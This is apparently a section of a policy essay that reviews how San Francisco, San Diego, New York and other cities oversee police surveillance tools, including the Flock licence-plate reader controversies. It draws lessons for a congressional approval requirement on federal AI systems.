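Departments were supposed to submit policies for their existing tools by the end of 2019. The Board adopted its first policy in July 2021 and had adopted 53 by August 2024. But 31 of the original tools still had no policy, including 22 that belonged to the police, such as GPS trackers and reconnaissance robots. The technology committee blamed the pandemic and a staff shortage. It had received no extra money for the law and had assigned one employee to run it. The police also had little reason to hurry, because a vote could only restrict tools they were already free to use.

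Federal agencies would have the same incentive if Congress exempted the AI systems they already had, and might rush to deploy more before the ban took effect. The ban should therefore cover existing systems after a grace period with a fixed end date, whether or not Congress has voted on them.

The auditors also checked annual reports for 12 technologies. Departments had submitted all of them on time, but some were nearly useless. The fire department wrote only that its drone technology "has been used according to policy". The police gave the number of alerts from their gunshot detectors but not how many were real. San Jose, in its report on its own detectors, classed 64% of alerts as real gunshots and 19% as false. The approval should therefore list the figures each report must contain, because departments can meet a deadline without providing useful information.

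In an emergency that threatens life, San Francisco departments may use a tool for up to seven days without a policy, and must tell the Board within 60 days. The auditors found six such reports, all from the police. Two were late, one by eight days and the other by 45. Nobody keeps a central record of emergency uses, so the auditors could count only those that departments had reported and posted online.

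The San Francisco audit does not count refused requests, and there seems to be no count across cities. *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances*, a page by Restore the Fourth, a privacy group that supports such laws, reports that police in Somerville, Massachusetts, withdrew requests for licence-plate readers and video-analysis software after the city council objected. A count of refusals would probably understate a council's influence, because departments may drop or narrow a request they expect the council to reject. The audit tested whether departments followed the procedure, not whether the police watched fewer people without good reason.

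### Why cities loosened their laws

The main complaint about these laws is that they cover too much. In San Francisco, a device that anonymously counts visitors to a park goes through the same process as a drone capable of face recognition. San Diego passed its law in 2022 after a controversy over police use of streetlight cameras. The city listed more than 300 technologies that would probably need review, and KPBS's *Gloria pushes for substantial changes to San Diego's surveillance technology rules* (2023) reported that one was Google Maps. StateScoop reported that by July 2023 the city had not fully reviewed any of them and would have to finish seven or eight a month to meet an extended deadline of September 2026.

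In January 2024 the San Diego council voted six to two to narrow the law. It exempted security cameras at public facilities, a police database and city staff on federal task forces, according to Courthouse News. One opponent, quoted by Government Technology, asked why the city didn't create a faster review if it was worried about missing grant deadlines.

San Francisco's voters loosened their law two months later. The police may now try a new tool for a year without a policy, and then keep using it until the Board rules on a policy for it. They no longer need a policy for public safety cameras, body cameras or drones in vehicle pursuits, even if the drones use face recognition. The stated aim was to reduce paperwork and make the police more effective. In December 2024 the Board replaced the annual report on each tool with one combined report per department every two years.

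The year-long trial nearly reverses the law for the police, because they can now start using a technology before the Board approves it, and the Board has to act to stop them. A similar exemption for AI pilots would nearly reverse an approval requirement in the same way.

Both cities had a fair complaint about harmless tools, but they responded by exempting some of the riskiest tools. San Jose instead lets its privacy office approve low-risk uses and sends only high-risk uses to the city council. The San Francisco auditors recommended a similar system, but the Board disagreed, saying that the technology committee already took a risk-based approach in practice. The dispute supports O'Keefe's advice to keep the list of protected use cases short, because a legislature that has to vote on harmless tools such as Google Maps will soon look for ways to reduce what it must vote on.

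Some exemptions stem from state law rather than workload. California stops cities from obstructing investigations by the sheriff and the district attorney, who are county officials. Each can claim an exemption by letter, and together they have exempted 48 technologies. San Francisco's police therefore need a policy to use a GPS tracker, but its sheriff does not. The two officials say publishing the details would help criminals avoid detection. The auditors suggested requiring a policy but keeping sensitive details confidential, which is roughly what a classified annex does for Congress.

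### New York's disclosure law

New York City's POST Act of 2020 requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology, but it doesn't let the city council vote on whether the police may use the technology. An inspector general audits the policies every year.

The audits found that the police could avoid public comment by applying an existing policy to a new device. They placed a robot dog called Digidog under the policy for an earlier robot dog instead of writing a new policy, according to *New York Police Department flouts technology oversight law, report finds* (2024). In December 2024, according to amNY, the inspector general reported that the police had expanded their use of drones without following their own supervision rules. Complaints at a council hearing two months later still included vague policies and the grouping of several technologies under one policy, according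 to citymeetings.nyc's *Recent reports and ongoing challenges in NYPD's compliance with the POST Act* (2025).

OIG-NYPD, the inspector general's office, reported that the police accepted 21 of its 24 audit recommendations from 2024. But acceptance doesn't guarantee that the police will carry out the recommendations, and the council has no upcoming vote on the technology that it could use to insist that they do.

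A vote gives a council the chance to send back a vague policy, but it doesn't guarantee good documents afterwards, as San Francisco's annual reports show. The New York cases also suggest that an agency should have to show that a new version fits the earlier approval before using it.

### What the licence-plate logs showed

The best evidence on making users state a purpose comes from licence-plate readers. Flock Safety operates cameras that record the plate and appearance of every passing vehicle. Rankin and Lauer (2026) report in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* that thousands of police agencies in 49 states can search and share the data. Officers must enter a reason for each search.

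In 2025 journalists obtained a log of searches of Flock cameras in Danville, Illinois. Officers from across the country had entered reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE". 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported more than 4,000 lookups that local and state police had made for federal authorities or with a possible immigration focus. ICE had no contract with Flock and got the data by asking local officers, some of whom described the help as an informal favour.

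Flock's chief executive later acknowledged in *Ensuring Local Compliance* (Langley, 2025) that the company had run limited pilots with two Department of Homeland Security agencies and that some of its public statements had been inaccurate.

Other cities then found similar searches. Dayton, Ohio, found about 7,100 immigration-related searches and shut its system down, according to Gadget Review's *Cleveland Flock Surveillance Network Used for Immigration Searches Despite Safeguards*. The Cleveland suburb of Shaker Heights had access to a filter that could block such searches but had never switched it on.

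Mountain View, California, discovered an even larger problem in early 2026. According to City of Berkeley (2026), a set of recommendations from Berkeley's police oversight board, Flock had enabled statewide searching on 29 of Mountain View's 30 cameras without telling the police there. Over more than a year, more than 250 California agencies made about 600,000 searches that the city had not authorised. The police chief turned off all the cameras. The number of searches is less alarming than it sounds, because one statewide search queries many cities' cameras at once, and most of those officers were probably looking for cars that had never been to Mountain View. But the city's access rules had failed for over a year without anyone there noticing.

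The FBI greatly reduced improper searches by leaving sensitive data out of searches by default. In Mountain View, however, the vendor changed a setting and exposed data. An outside auditor of the crime-search system should therefore check its settings as well as its log.

The reason field did little to prevent any of this. It was useful because many officers answered it honestly, perhaps because they saw nothing wrong with the search or didn't expect anyone to read the answer, and because outsiders did read the answers. Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*, a page on a campaign site opposed to the cameras, estimates that a town reviewing its nationwide log would have to check about 150,000 searches a week. At one minute each, that would take 2,500 hours a week, the work of more than 60 full-time staff. Many entries gave only "inv" or "sus" as the reason.

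### Filters, menus and automated audits

Flock responded with a series of changes to its software.

| When | What changed | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | The software blocks searches if the reason contains certain prohibited words | Officers can use a different word |
| December 2025 | Officers must choose an offence from a menu | Officers can choose a false one |
| December 2025 | Logs shared between agencies omit officers' names and the plates they searched | A city can no longer see who searched its cameras, or for which car |
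| By January 2027 | Every search needs a case number, and software looks for unusual searches | The officer's own department reviews them |

Flock Safety told California agencies that its filter blocked words related to immigration and reproductive healthcare. But the ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* reports that the software accepted "investigation" and even "hehehe" as reasons for a search. The company says the menu of reasons it later introduced makes audits more consistent. This is probably true, since software can count menu choices far more easily than free text, but a menu also makes it easier for officers to give a false reason that looks normal.

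In 2021, the FBI replaced its menu of reasons with explanations that staff wrote themselves. A good form would require both a menu choice and a written explanation, so that software could count the choices and a person could check a sample of them against the explanations.

The third change makes outside review harder. Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* quotes a police reply saying that Flock removed the names and plates to protect officers and active investigations. Flock also lets agencies leave the search reason out of the logs they publish. Flock Safety's *Policy Pulse* explains that officers sometimes enter sensitive details there. These concerns are legitimate, but outsiders need the fields that Flock removed or made optional to spot misuse. Congress could avoid this conflict by requiring every field to stay in the log and limiting who may see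 it.

In August 2026 Flock announced that it would make several optional safeguards compulsory by 1 January. If the audit tool detects abnormal behaviour, it will lock the user out until the department reviews the case. Emergency searches without a case number will go to review automatically.

Some evidence suggests that the tool catches personal misuse. That same week, the police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees, including four officers, over accusations that they had searched for friends and family and let an outside officer use the system. The department said it learned of this through Flock's voluntary audit function. Rankin and Lauer also cite a Washington Post count of nearly 50 officers charged or accused over unauthorised searches, many for current or former partners.

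These cases don't show how much the tool misses. Marlow, a lawyer at the ACLU, points out that nobody has independently evaluated it. An officer who looks up a former partner every night leaves an unusual pattern, but if 40 investigators carry out the same improper order, their activity may look normal. Even if the software flagged that activity, it would alert the department that gave the order.

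Flock is also cutting the standard time it keeps data from 30 days to seven, with an exception for evidence tied to a case. This may protect more people than the menus do, because officers can't search deleted records, whatever their motive. An approval of the crime-search system could also require the agency to delete its combined copy of the data after a short period, even if the original mortgage and tax files have to stay where they are. The rule should bind the vendor too. Berkeley's oversight board noted that Flock's contract let the company keep anonymised data derived from the city's records for ever. The audit log should be kept longer than the data so that evidence of misuse isn't deleted with it.

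### How San Diego changed its mind

San Diego's council votes every year on whether the police may keep their surveillance tools. In December 2025 it let them keep all 54, including Flock's license plate readers, by five votes to three, according to Tamrat. The city's privacy board had recommended that San Diego stop using Flock and had listed 31 changes needed to run the system properly. A council committee had approved the readers without any of those changes, Times of San Diego reported. Testimony and debate before the final vote lasted nearly six hours, an average of less than seven minutes per technology.

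The police had a serious case for the license plate readers. They told KPBS (2025) that they had used the readers in more than 600 investigations, arrested more than 450 suspects and recovered over $6 million in stolen property. These figures don't show how many of those cases the police would have solved without the readers.

In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed that San Diego police had signed a contract for another Flock product, Nova, without putting it through the review process. Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026) reported that nobody had told the privacy board, whose chair then asked for a more formal role in such decisions. In San Diego, the department that wants a tool first judges whether it counts as surveillance technology. Seattle partly addresses this problem by making such judgments visible to the council. City of Seattle's *CTO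 Quarterly Determination Reports* explains that the chief technology officer must send the council a quarterly list of every technology reviewed for coverage, with reasons. Congress could require a similar list of every AI system that an agency has judged to be "narrow" or outside the protected use cases.

The council reversed itself in November. News broke on the 12th that the police had allegedly used the readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation, and four days later the council voted 7–0 to end the programme. PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a republished KPBS story, reports that the council's president had moved the annual review forward from December. Mayor Todd Gloria, who had defended the readers in October, said that "safeguards alone are not enough". He waived his veto and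 promised to turn the cameras off within 24 hours.

The annual review gave the council a ready opportunity to act, but enough members changed their votes only after a scandal about two identifiable people. In the previous review, 11 months earlier, the council had approved everything despite the privacy board's objections. The Patriot Act's renewals followed a similar course before and after Edward Snowden's disclosures.

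### What carries over to Congress

Congress would probably find it harder to learn of misuse than these cities did. Journalists and residents uncovered much of the Flock story by requesting police logs under state public records laws. Federal law lets agencies withhold classified records and many investigative files, so journalists would rarely obtain a crime-search log. Inspection by GAO and congressional staff from both parties is therefore more important than equivalent audits are in a city.

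Cancelling a system would be harder too. San Diego's mayor gave way when six of the nine council members, enough to override a veto, seemed ready to end the programme. A president who wanted to keep the crime-search system could veto a bill to end it, which is another reason to rely on a sunset clause. An agency that had replaced its investigators with AI also could not return to its old methods the next day, as San Diego's detectives could if they lost the cameras.

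Congress can regulate every federal agency, whereas San Francisco could not make its own sheriff follow its law. But Congress has less control over local police, who have run searches for ICE as a favour. A federal agency without an approval could ask a local force to search a similar system and send back the names. The approval requirement should therefore treat a search that someone else runs at an agency's request as the agency's own.

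The number of votes need not be a problem for Congress, which would consider a handful of systems instead of 300, but each system would be much harder to describe. A licence-plate reader does roughly one thing, so a council can understand it in an afternoon. The cities' experience is therefore better evidence of whether a legislature will keep up with its paperwork than of whether it can judge a general-purpose AI system.
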